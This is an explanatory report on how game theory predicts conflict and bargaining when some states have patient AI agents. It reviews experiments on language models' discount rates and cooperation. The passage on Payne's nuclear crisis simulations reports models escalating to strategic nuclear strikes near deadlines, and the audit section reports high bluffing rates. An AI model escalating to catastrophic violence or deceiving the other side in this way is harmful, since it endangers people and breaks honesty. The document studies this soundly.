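# Patient AI agents held by some states and not by others: what game theory predicts for the transition period

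## What patience means in game theory, and why an uneven transition might be dangerous

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Political scientists use it to explain why states bargain, keep or break agreements, and sometimes go to war. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, raise a new question for this work because some states may be able to let them plan, bargain and compete on their behalf before other states can. These agents may also give the distant future more weight than human governments do. The transition period runs from when the first state gets such agents to when its main rivals get them.

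No published model appears to treat exactly this situation. The nearest results come from research on ordinary states and on AI races in general. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could make war more likely by creating doubt about the balance of power and fear that it is shifting. They consider how capable the systems are, but not how patient. In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) notes that a single dominant actor should at first sight make conflict less likely, at least once it is dominant. If so, the main concern is the period before an actor becomes dominant.

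### A dispute between two states

In a hypothetical example, State A and State B both claim a gas field under the sea between them. The field yields 100 units a year, and for now each state takes 50. If they fought, each would be equally likely to win, the winner would keep the whole field from then on, and each side would lose 10 units for every year of fighting. A has patient AI agents that act for it over long periods and weigh later results almost as heavily as immediate ones, while B relies on ministers and officials.

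On these numbers, both states do better by keeping the current split than by fighting. War offers each an even chance of the whole field, which is worth about half the field, minus the losses from fighting. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the starting point for most later work, generalizes this point. Because both sides lose something in a war, there is nearly always some division they would both prefer to fighting. The puzzle is why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division or to keep to it.

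### The discount factor

A discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. Suppose A discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and B at 10 per cent. A's discount factor is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and B's is 1/1.10, or about 0.91. This small difference compounds each year, so a hundred units due in ten years are worth 90.5 units to A today and 38.6 to B. If the payment is due in fifty years, it is worth 61 units to A and less than one to B. The gas field, held for ever, is worth 10,100 units to A and 1,100 to B.

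In game theory, patience means a discount factor close to 1. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) point out in *Stall Wars* that a low discount factor may reflect impatience or doubt about how long the dealings will go on. They add that models of war usually give both states the same discount factor for mathematical convenience, with little evidence for the choice. That assumption could mislead during an uneven transition, when only some states have patient AI agents.

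### Three things people mean by a patient machine

Calling an AI agent patient can mean three things: that it gives weight to later payoffs, that it can carry out long plans without losing track of them, or that it can endure long waits because it faces no elections, does not tire and is not replaced by a successor with different ideas. In the formal results, patience has only the first meaning. The second is called "long planning" here, and the third "staying power".

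A state can plan far ahead without being patient. State B, for example, might buy software that schedules a thirty-year shipbuilding programme flawlessly, but its government might still cancel the programme before the next election. In a model of war, better planning would most naturally raise B's chance of winning and leave its discount factor unchanged.

Staying power is harder to separate from patience, since political scientists often include it in the discount factor. Spaniel and colleagues cite a literature in which secure autocrats have longer time horizons than democratic leaders, who face term limits and voters, though autocrats under immediate threat also pursue short-term gains. But Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that nobody can observe a discount rate directly and calls matching discount rates to types of regime "a perilous exercise".

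With AI agents, it is also unclear whose discount factor counts. If A's government can overrule its agents whenever an election approaches, A as a whole may be hardly more patient than B. The example assumes that the agents' long view determines what A does. Finding out whether real AI agents are patient in any of these ways requires experiments.

### Why patience usually helps, and where it stops helping

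The best-known argument about patience is hopeful and comes from repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again. Clifton gives a standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, which scholars often use to model arms races. If A and B both hold back from arming, each loses 1. If both arm, each loses 2. If only one arms, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. If the game is played only once, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and end up worse off than if both had held back.

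When states deal with each other repeatedly, the gain from cheating once has to be weighed against later losses. Suppose a state gains 1 this year by breaking an arms agreement. If its rival responds by arming permanently, the state loses 1 in every later year, compared with having kept the agreement. The shadow of the future is how much expected later dealings influence a choice made now. It is long when players are patient and expect to keep meeting, and a long shadow makes cheating not worthwhile.

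Fearon describes a case in which patience cannot sustain cooperation, however much the players value the future. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Repeating the game doesn't help them cooperate, because a dead man cannot retaliate. The AI counterpart is a state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. No one could punish such a state for breaking its word. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above one half that a country would gain this advantage if it alone developed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

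If such a lead were within reach, A's patience would seem to offer B little reassurance. A patient state has the most to lose from spoiling a long relationship, but it also puts the highest value on a permanent gain. This is an inference, not a theorem from the literature.

### Power shifts and promises that cannot bind

Now suppose that over the next five years, A's agents will improve its weapons and logistics enough to raise its chance of winning a war from one in two to four in five. This is a power shift, a change over time in what each side could obtain by fighting. Today B can hold out for about half the field, because it could expect to get about that much from a war. In five years it could hold out for a fifth at most.

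A may promise to leave B its 50 units, but once A is stronger, it will have an incentive to demand more, and B's best option will be to concede. This is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use strength it gains later. Fearon stresses that the problem can arise even when neither state is greedy or deceived and both agree exactly on who is stronger. B may prefer to fight now if the decline it expects is large enough relative to the losses from a war. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept more than a later attack.

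A war of this kind, started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, is a preventive war, whereas a pre-emptive war responds to an attack thought to be imminent. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish the two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, uses "pre-emptive" for a war to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence years later. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common historically, but the two kinds of war have a similar logic. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), drawing on Powell (2006), explain that when striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back lets that advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and very fast shift in power.

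Chadefaux asks why the rising state does not give up some of its future strength. In his model, if states can bargain over the sources of power as well as over territory, no power shift leads to war, however large or rapid. He points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and four other powers scrapped ships to limit their fleets. He concedes that states cannot usually hand over knowledge, training or experience, though he thinks these count for little without material means. AI depends on both material means and knowledge. A could dismantle data centres or ship chips to B, but it could hardly give up its knowledge of an algorithm.

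The difficulty of observing a rival's build-up raises a similar problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, reports their argument that stronger states would deter any build-up they could fully see, so the commitment problem would never arise. Satellites can show a rival's data centres fairly well, but they reveal much less about what is running inside.

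### Two opposite reasons to strike

During the transition, both states could have a motive for war. B, which is behind, may attack to stop A from pulling further ahead. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes an economic version of this motive, in which a weaker state may fight, even against poor odds, because the stronger one cannot commit not to exploit its dominant position and so holds back the weaker one's growth. A, which is ahead, may attack before its lead ends. Once B is about to get its own agents, A is in effect a declining power. The Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon* sets out the conventional view that declining powers have strong reasons to fight before a challenger overtakes them.

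Unequal patience affects these two motives differently. Chadefaux finds that when the things in dispute are sources of power, bargaining can fail if the declining state values the future more than the rising one. A patient rising state can make generous concessions now because its growing strength will make up for them later. An impatient one will not make them, so a patient declining state will not accept the deal. Spaniel and colleagues attribute a similar view to the political scientist David Edelstein, who they say holds that the incentive for preventive war is greatest when the declining state is patient and the rising state is impatient.

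Applying this to A and B is an inference, but it suggests that the start of the transition is less dangerous than the end. While A pulls ahead, the riser is patient and the decliner is not, which is the less dangerous combination. When B begins to catch up, A becomes the decliner, patient and with something to lose, while B becomes the riser and remains impatient until its own agents arrive. On this argument, the leader is the greater concern, although most worry about AI and war centres on the state that is behind.

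Neither motive makes war likely by itself. According to the Modern War Institute, Edelstein's book argues that rising and declining powers cooperate far more often than theory suggests, and looks for the reason in how leaders discount the future. *The Persistence of Great Power Politics* attributes decades of cooperation between the United States and China to their particular combination of time horizons, so different horizons can also help keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues add AI-specific reasons why a state might not attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. They still think either country might risk nuclear war if it clearly saw the other's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

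### Patience by itself, or patience through power?

In the argument so far, the danger comes from a change in power, and patience increases or reduces it. State A is more patient than state B if it cares more about later years, and more powerful if it would do better in a war. AI agents might create both differences at once, and the question is whether the difference in patience causes instability by itself or only through the difference in power.

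Spaniel and colleagues come closest to a formal answer on whether unequal patience can cause war. Their model assumes that power never shifts and that both states have all the relevant information. Under these assumptions, different discount factors alone do not produce war, but they can if fighting takes time and the more patient state would hold less of the prize during the war than it would expect to hold at the end, given its strength.

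In the gas field example, suppose the odds are still even, but a war would last ten years and B's ships would control most of the field during it, leaving A 20 units a year and B 80. After subtracting the costs of fighting and discounting at the rates above, war is worth a steady 46 units a year to A, which cares mostly about the years after the war, when it has an even chance of holding the whole field. War is worth a steady 62 to B, which cares mostly about the decade of fighting, when it holds most of the field. Together they require 108 units a year, but the field yields only 100, so no fixed split will satisfy both. If B also discounted at 1 per cent, it would settle for 52, the total would be 98, and a deal would be possible.

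Both sides would prefer a deal to this war, with B taking 80 units for ten years and the two sharing equally afterwards. The deal fails because, when the ten years are up, B would rather fight to keep its 80 for another decade, and A knows it. So the commitment problem can appear without any power shift. Spaniel and colleagues interpret the Vietnam War partly in this way, with a patient North Vietnam facing an American government that could keep South Vietnam in existence just by continuing to fight.

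The conditions for war are narrow. Peace returns if the war would end at once, if it would never end, or if what A holds in wartime matches its strength. A rise in A's strength can break that last condition. If A still holds 50 units a year during the fighting, but its agents have already raised its chance of victory to four in five, A requires 76 units and B requires 32, again a total of 108. A new technology can raise a state's strength much faster than it changes what the state holds. Agents that combined patience with skill at long planning would widen both the gap in patience between the states and the gap between A's strength and its holdings.

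## How patient today's AI agents are, and which states have them

The danger described so far depends on AI agents giving the distant future real weight, and on some states having such agents while their rivals do not. Researchers have begun to test how patient AI is, mostly by studying language models, the AI systems trained on text that underlie today's agents. Whether only some states have patient agents is harder to settle, partly because a user can make some models more or less patient with a single sentence.

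### Choosing between sooner and later money

Economists measure people's patience by offering them a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave such choices to twelve models from six companies. In each of eight questions, the model could have 20 cents in four weeks or a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. The model had to name the first question where it would choose to wait. An early switch indicates patience, because the model accepts a small premium for waiting. Mazyaki and colleagues used the answers to calculate a discount factor for the three-week gap, on a scale from 0.62 to 0.95.

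They then told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and xAI's grok-3-mini, moved across almost the whole scale. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The other ten moved much less, and some, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini were also more willing to wait in the role of a finance minister and less willing in a national disaster. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no difference.

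These answers probably do not express a preference. Some models gave the same answer in every trial, while others gave answers that looked random. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model how it had reached its choice, it replied that it had no preferences and no use for money, and had modelled how people commonly decide.

The scale also stops too early to compare the patience of states. A discount factor of 0.95 over three weeks is about 0.41 over a year, which would be extreme impatience in a government. State A and State B from the gas field example, which discount at 1 and 10 per cent a year, would both wait three weeks for 20 cents rather than take 19 now, so they would receive the same score. The task can detect a model that behaves like an impatient shopper, but it can't distinguish a patient state from an ordinary one.

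*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) directly compares the patience of language models with that of people. It mainly studies Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and uses a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between sooner and later payments. Psychologists usually fit the answers to a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's present value is the reward divided by 1 + *k* × delay, so a higher *k* means less patience. Human control groups have a *k* of about 0.013, while the language models had values below 0.005, three to eight times lower.

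That gap can be expressed in dollars by treating *k* as a rate per day, as is usual with this questionnaire, and extending the curve to a payment of $100 due in a year. The payment is worth about $17 today at the human figure and between $39 and $63 at the models' figures. It would be worth $91 to State B and $99 to State A. The extension is rough, since the questionnaire covers modest sums and delays of up to about six months. Still, "more patient than humans" here means more patient than individuals choosing between small payments, not more patient than a finance ministry, which is the relevant comparison for relations between states.

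The models' patience was also unstable. Asking the 4-billion-parameter model to reason step by step made it less patient, while the same request made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and gave a deadline by which the money had to arrive. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could meet it, but Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended on the order in which the options appeared, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

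The model that chose the ten-year payment had failed to connect the payment with the deadline. In the terms used earlier, it lacked long planning, though its choice could be mistaken for patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave this test to 30 models, and only large commercial ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Some smaller Anthropic models chose correctly by using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

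Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the preference by altering the model's internal activity. They located the parts of Qwen3-4B that most affect its choices between short-term and long-term options, and added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity there. At a strong setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose about 3.4-fold. In free writing, the model moved from dealing with emergencies to discussing strategy. Even stronger settings made its writing worse. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that an owner with access to a model's internals may be able to adjust its patience without instructing it.

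### When the game may end soon

Questionnaires record a model's stated choices. Repeated games are closer to dealings between states, because a model's choice affects how others treat it later. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and Google in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Twenty-four players met in pairs over five phases, and the more successful types of player multiplied from one phase to the next.

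Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and told the models what it was. For a player who wants the highest total score, a 10 per cent chance of ending works much like a discount factor of 0.9, a 25 per cent chance like 0.75, and a 75 per cent chance like 0.25. With the payoffs they used, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a betrayal maximises that player's score only if the factor is at least 0.5. The player should therefore cooperate with such a partner when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, and betray it when the chance is 75 per cent.

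Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly followed this pattern. It cooperated 85 per cent of the time when matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending, 77 per cent at a 25 per cent chance, and 2 per cent at a 75 per cent chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88, 87 and 96 per cent of the time under the same conditions, so it cooperated most when matches were likely to be shortest. Because of this, both copies of the OpenAI model had disappeared by the third phase of the tournament with the shortest matches, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the contrast between the models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

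The experiment measures how a model responds to the shadow of the future, but not how much weight it would give the future by default, since the prompt told it to maximize its total score. The same limit applies to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which stated the discount factor explicitly. Agents took turns as donor and recipient, and a donor could give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. No pair met twice, so a donor could gain only through reputation, which recipients spread by posting public messages about how donors had behaved. With these payoffs, generosity can sustain itself if the discount factor is at least 0.2.

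Zhu and colleagues tried factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. The table gives the share of decisions in which donors paid, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Type in Zhu and colleagues | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | reasoning | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | reasoning | 52% | 65% | 73% |
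| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The best reasoning models behaved almost as the theory predicts, and in their written reflections they weighed what they would save by refusing once against the later harm of a bad reputation. GPT-4o mini gave almost every time, whatever the factor, much as it had kept cooperating in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest matches. Assigned patience did not lead the reasoning models to give to strangers unless others would hear of a refusal. When Zhu and colleagues removed the public messages and kept the factor at 0.99, none of the four reasoning models ever gave.

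Reasoning models look much less far-sighted in *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Jung and colleagues had small models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous and exploitative opponents. One model, Qwen3-8B, often betrayed because it calculated that betrayal gives the higher payoff in a single round whatever the opponent does. That is correct for one round, but it doesn't hold over the whole game. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents widened from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same sentence did not help a model trained mainly to follow instructions.

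The two studies are easier to reconcile if a model's patience comes largely from the task it receives. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to maximize a discounted long-run total and gave them the discount factor. Jung and colleagues' models had to work out for themselves that the whole game mattered, and a hint was enough for one of them. Model size probably contributes too, since Jung and colleagues tested models small enough to run on modest hardware. On present evidence, a capable reasoning model can act on a discount rate it is given but has no settled rate that it carries from one task to the next.

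If A's agents take their discount factor from an instruction, A chooses how patient to be and could choose differently next year. In the models of war described earlier, by contrast, the discount factor is a fixed trait of each state.

### Crises with and without a deadline

Games with two moves and a few numbers are much simpler than a confrontation between nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three more advanced models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of two rival nuclear-armed states. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, while the other had stronger conventional forces and leaders inclined to take risks. The 21 games covered seven kinds of crisis, including disputes over resources, tests of an alliance and fears of a first strike.

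On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available moves ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen move with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident was told. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

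Nine games had no stated end and twelve had a deadline, and the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.2 reversed between the two sets. Claude won all its open-ended games and a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. When the two played each other, Claude won 3–0 without a deadline and lost 0–3 with one. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 looked passive when the crisis could go on indefinitely, but became calculating, hawkish and willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at the deadline.

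Restraint in an open-ended crisis is therefore weak evidence of restraint in general. The deadline shortened the future in which patience could bring a benefit, while the model and its training stayed the same. Both states may see the transition period as a deadline, A because its lead will expire and B because its chance to stop A is closing. Applying Payne's result to the transition period is an inference from 21 simulated confrontations, but it suggests that testing an agent in calm, open-ended conditions would miss the behaviour that matters most.

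Other results give little support to the idea that AI strategists would be gentle by default. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Payne also found that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict, which counts against the argument that patient agents would keep the peace by building reputations for doing what they say.

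Three games between the same two models are a small sample, and errors in such experiments can be hard to notice. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined their own 1,855 games. Some models had reached their output limit before finishing their reasoning and returned empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. This error produced one model's entire published profile. They also found that rewording the instructions left one Claude model's rate of bluffing at about 59 per cent but raised GPT-4o mini's from 8 per cent to about 65 per cent. GPT-4o mini is the model that cooperated almost unconditionally in the experiments of Payne and Alloui-Cros and of Zhu and colleagues, and that behaviour may owe as much to the wording of those games as to any general tendency to cooperate.

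### Long tasks and long views

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long skilled people took to do the same tasks. It is not a measure of patience, although the name may suggest one. A model with a time horizon of eight hours can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

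METR's procedure measures what a model can complete, which is one part of long planning as this report uses the term. It doesn't measure patience, because the model never has to give up something now to have more later.

The term "time horizon" can be confusing because political scientists use it for how far ahead a leader cares, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues use it for the date at which someone judges the results of a decision. A rising METR figure still matters for relations between states because better planning can make a state stronger. Better planning can also make a high discount factor more useful, since a state gains little from valuing a distant goal it cannot reach.

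### Who could have patient agents

The transition period would hardly exist if patience alone made a state's agents dangerous, because agents are easy to make patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues pushed a model from the Chinese company Alibaba towards long-term choices, and ran nearly all of their experiments on a single laptop. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, made the model that tracked the stated discount factor most cleanly in Zhu and colleagues' table. Both companies release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that make up the trained system so that others can run and alter it. A government with modest means could download one and instruct it to value the year 2076 almost as highly as 2027.

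Competence seems less evenly spread. The models that passed the deadline test almost without error all came from three American companies, which let customers use their strongest models over the internet but do not publish the weights. One question about investments is weak evidence for ranking countries, and the test doesn't measure how many months other developers need to catch up. It shows that a weak model can have a long-term preference without being able to act on it coherently. State B might therefore be able to make its agents as patient as A's immediately, but need more time to make them as competent.

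B could try to rent that skill from a company in A. But a company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a customer, limit what the customer may do, or withdraw the service during a dispute. B's plans would also pass through computers subject to A's laws. Few governments would let an agent bargain against A from one of A's data centres. For decisions about war, B would probably need a model it could run at home.

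Running AI agents domestically requires chips, and the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Such controls limit how large a model a rival can train and how many copies it can run at once, but they have almost no effect on how patient those copies are. If an embargo succeeded, state A's agents could for a time be much more capable than state B's while both followed equally patient instructions. The usual game-theoretic models of power shifts, which assume equally patient states, would describe that period better than models that assume unequal patience.

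How long the transition lasts therefore depends on what B lacks. If B's agents are only less patient than A's, B could close the gap in an afternoon. If they are worse at planning, the gap would last until B could train, download or steal a comparable model, and a shortage of chips would prolong it. The gap might also reopen each time A's companies produced a better model, making the transition a series of short leads with no clear end.

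Rivals would find it hard to tell where they stood in such a series. Satellites cannot detect a sentence in a prompt or a small adjustment inside a model. Even from an open-weight model, rivals could learn only what it might do, since its owner can add private instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' game, o4-mini paid in 97 per cent of decisions with a factor of 0.5 and 98 per cent with a factor of 0.99, so an observer who saw only its choices could not have told a fairly impatient agent from an extremely patient one. The difference would appear only when a large immediate gain led the impatient agent to stop paying, and by then the information might come too late.

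### Having a model and letting it decide

A state that has AI agents also does not necessarily let them make its decisions. Payne reports that defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries are exploring AI as an aid to human judgment, for instance in analysing intelligence and planning for contingencies. An AI adviser adds little to a state's patience if ministers can overrule it. None of the experiments described here gave a model control over anything real, and companies have since released stronger models than those tested.

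Delegation would not make the patience permanent either. In Mazyaki and colleagues' experiment, two opposite one-sentence instructions moved DeepSeek-reasoner across most of the scale, and a new government could make a similar change on its first day in office. Lasting patience would require a rule or institution that prevented a state's leaders from changing the agent's goals, and many governments would be reluctant to accept such a limit.

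States may therefore delegate to AI agents in a different order from the one in which they acquire them. Suppose A has a capable agent in 2028 but, after long parliamentary debate, gives it authority over arms negotiations only in 2033. B obtains a slightly weaker agent in 2030 and, having fewer institutional checks, gives it the same authority within a year. From 2031 to 2033, B is the state with the patient agent for the purposes of the theory, although A leads in the technology throughout. An analyst who ranked the two states by their best models would wrongly conclude that A had the patient agent in those years.

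## Bargaining between a patient state and an impatient one

A government that lets a patient agent negotiate for it can get better terms because the agent is willing to wait. The standard explanation comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's proposal. There is no deadline, and the only penalty for rejecting a proposal is delay.

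To fit this model, suppose nobody has drilled the gas field yet, and no company will until State A and State B sign a treaty dividing the 100 units a year it would yield. Each year without a treaty is then a year without gas. Suppose also, for now, that neither state would fight over the field.

### How the model divides the field

A makes the first offer, and each round of talks takes a year. Let *x* be the share A gets when A proposes, and *y* the share B gets when B proposes. If B rejects A's offer, it can get *y* next year, which is worth δB·*y* to it today. A has no reason to offer more than that, and B has no reason to accept less, so

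1 − *x* = δB·*y*

When B proposes, it likewise leaves A just enough to make waiting pointless:

1 − *y* = δA·*x*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A's share as the first proposer:

*x* = (1 − δB) / (1 − δA·δB)

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves the result without the simplifying assumption that a proposer's share stays the same from one round to the next. He takes the highest and lowest shares that a proposer could get in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning alone, and shows that both equal *x*. The proof excludes threats that a player would not carry out, because any division could be an equilibrium if they counted. For example, B might announce that it will refuse anything below half. But if B expects half next year and has a discount factor of 0.90, that half is worth 45 per cent now, so B would do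 better to accept an offer of 46 per cent.

The table applies the formula to the field, with A making the first offer.

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | Units a year to A | Units a year to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 53 | 47 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 69 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 92 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 |

When both states are equally impatient, A gets slightly more than half because it makes the first offer. If A's agent then raises its factor to 0.99, A gets 92 units. The order of offers then hardly matters, since A would still get 91 if B went first. Once B has a patient agent too, A falls back to about half the field, slightly less than it had at the start (last row). Any treaty that A can sign during the transition period is therefore worth more to it than one signed afterwards.

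When rounds are short, the division depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two states' discount rates. A state that discounts at 1 per cent a year gets about ten elevenths of what is being divided against one that discounts at 10 per cent. A state that discounts at 0.1 per cent gets the same share against one that discounts at 1 per cent, though both are very patient by ordinary standards. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) object that slight impatience between offers, a marginal feature of the problem, determines the whole outcome.

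Rubinstein also considers players who pay a fixed cost for every round instead of discounting. The first proposer gets the entire pie if its cost is even slightly lower than the other player's. This version models staying power more than patience. Another month of talks costs an AI agent only the electricity, while ministers may face bad headlines and lose votes.

The two sides agree at once, however lopsided the division. B accepts 8 units in the first round because if it refused, it would get 9 units a year later, which are worth 8 today at its discount factor. Patience affects how much each side gets but does not by itself cause delay or conflict.

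Immediate agreement depends on the states doing little to affect each other while they disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players act between offers in ways that affect each other's payoffs, as states do when they impose sanctions or harass each other's ships. The game can then have several equilibria, and in some of them fully informed players delay agreement.

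### Do patient people bargain better?

Until recently there was little direct evidence that patience helps real bargainers. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, recruited 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, and had pairs of them divide $50 by alternating offers. The talks took minutes, but each rejection delayed the eventual payment. In the main version of the experiment, the delay was a week for one bargainer and a month for the other, and both knew this. After each rejection there was also a 25 per cent chance that the game would end and neither would get anything. Each student played ten games with changing partners.

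The weekly bargainers lose less by waiting, so they should behave like the more patient side and ask for more. They asked for only slightly more, with opening demands averaging 54.1 per cent of the money, against 52.1 per cent for the monthly bargainers. In the last five games, when the students had more experience, the gap widened from 2 points to about 3. Roughly half of all opening proposals were equal splits, and about three quarters of games ended with the first offer.

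The small gap is partly due to the experiment's design. Kim and colleagues could not predict exact shares because they did not know how impatient the students were. If the students discounted at about 1 per cent a week, Rubinstein's formula would give 60 per cent to a weekly bargainer who proposed first and 55 per cent to a monthly one. The risk that the game would end, which both faced equally, would outweigh the difference in delay. The observed effect is smaller than this prediction but not far from it. The experiment did not test a difference in discount rates close to the tenfold one that produces a split of 92 to 8.

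The advantage also disappeared when Kim and colleagues added a week's delay to every payment, including payments for immediate agreement. Both groups then demanded 53.2 per cent on average. In another version, each rejection delayed both bargainers' payments by a week, but one bargainer would have to wait a week even for an immediate deal. That bargainer demanded more, 53.3 per cent against 51.9. Steady discounting cannot explain this difference. The difference is consistent with present bias, an extra reluctance to give up something available today, which the delayed bargainer could exploit in an opponent who would be paid that day. By analogy, B's bargaining position might be weakest when its ministers could announce a deal before an election.

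In an earlier experiment, as Kim and colleagues describe it, Manzini (2001) measured each participant's discount factor and then told the proposers how patient their opponents were. Participants were paid the next day if they agreed in the first round and a month later if they agreed in the second. The proposers' opening offers were almost unrelated to what they had learned about their opponents. Manzini concluded that the task of bargaining draws attention away from time. *Bargaining and Time Preferences* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2020), an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' research, reviews an older experiment in which the risk of breakdown after a rejection ranged from 1 in 10 to 5 in 6, and average opening demands did not change.

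The new study differs from Manzini's mainly in how it made patience visible. A week against a month is easier to grasp than an abstract number like a measured discount factor. When Kim and colleagues measured the patience of some of their own students, it barely predicted how those students bargained either. Bargaining seems to depend on how patient each side believes the other to be.

A concern for fairness probably also kept the students' demands down. An AI agent told to maximize its state's total might have no preference for an equal split, but B's negotiators and voters would, and they might refuse 8 units out of anger even if accepting them would leave B better off. The model leaves out that kind of refusal.

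### Handing the negotiation to an agent

An impatient government can bargain as if it were patient by delegating to a patient agent. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side can see that they are hard to change. Economists now call this strategic delegation.

Suppose A's ministers have a discount factor of 0.90 and their AI agent has one of 0.99. When it is B's turn to propose, the agent would refuse anything below 91 units, because it would rather wait a year and get 92. The ministers, negotiating for themselves, would accept 47. A's extra bargaining power comes from the difference between the lowest offer the agent would accept and the lowest the ministers would.

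A benefits at once only if B knows that A's agent is more patient. If B takes the agent for an ordinary negotiator, it will offer 47 units, the agent will refuse, and both states may lose a year or more of gas before B learns of the agent's patience. Later formal work, including Michael Katz's 1991 article on agents with hidden contracts, found that instructions the other side cannot observe often fail to work as a commitment.

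A must also find it hard to recall the agent. If ministers can take over the talks in an afternoon, B can refuse the agent's terms and wait for the ministers to lose patience. B is then in effect bargaining with the ministers, whose discount factor is 0.90, and A again gets roughly half the field.

Today's AI agents run on private instructions that are easy to change, so B can't be sure that A's agent will stay patient. A could publish the agent's instructions and let B's inspectors check them, or pass a law that makes ministers wait two years before overruling the agent. Such a law would persuade B because it would take control away from A's government, but the government would then be unable to correct the agent's mistakes quickly.

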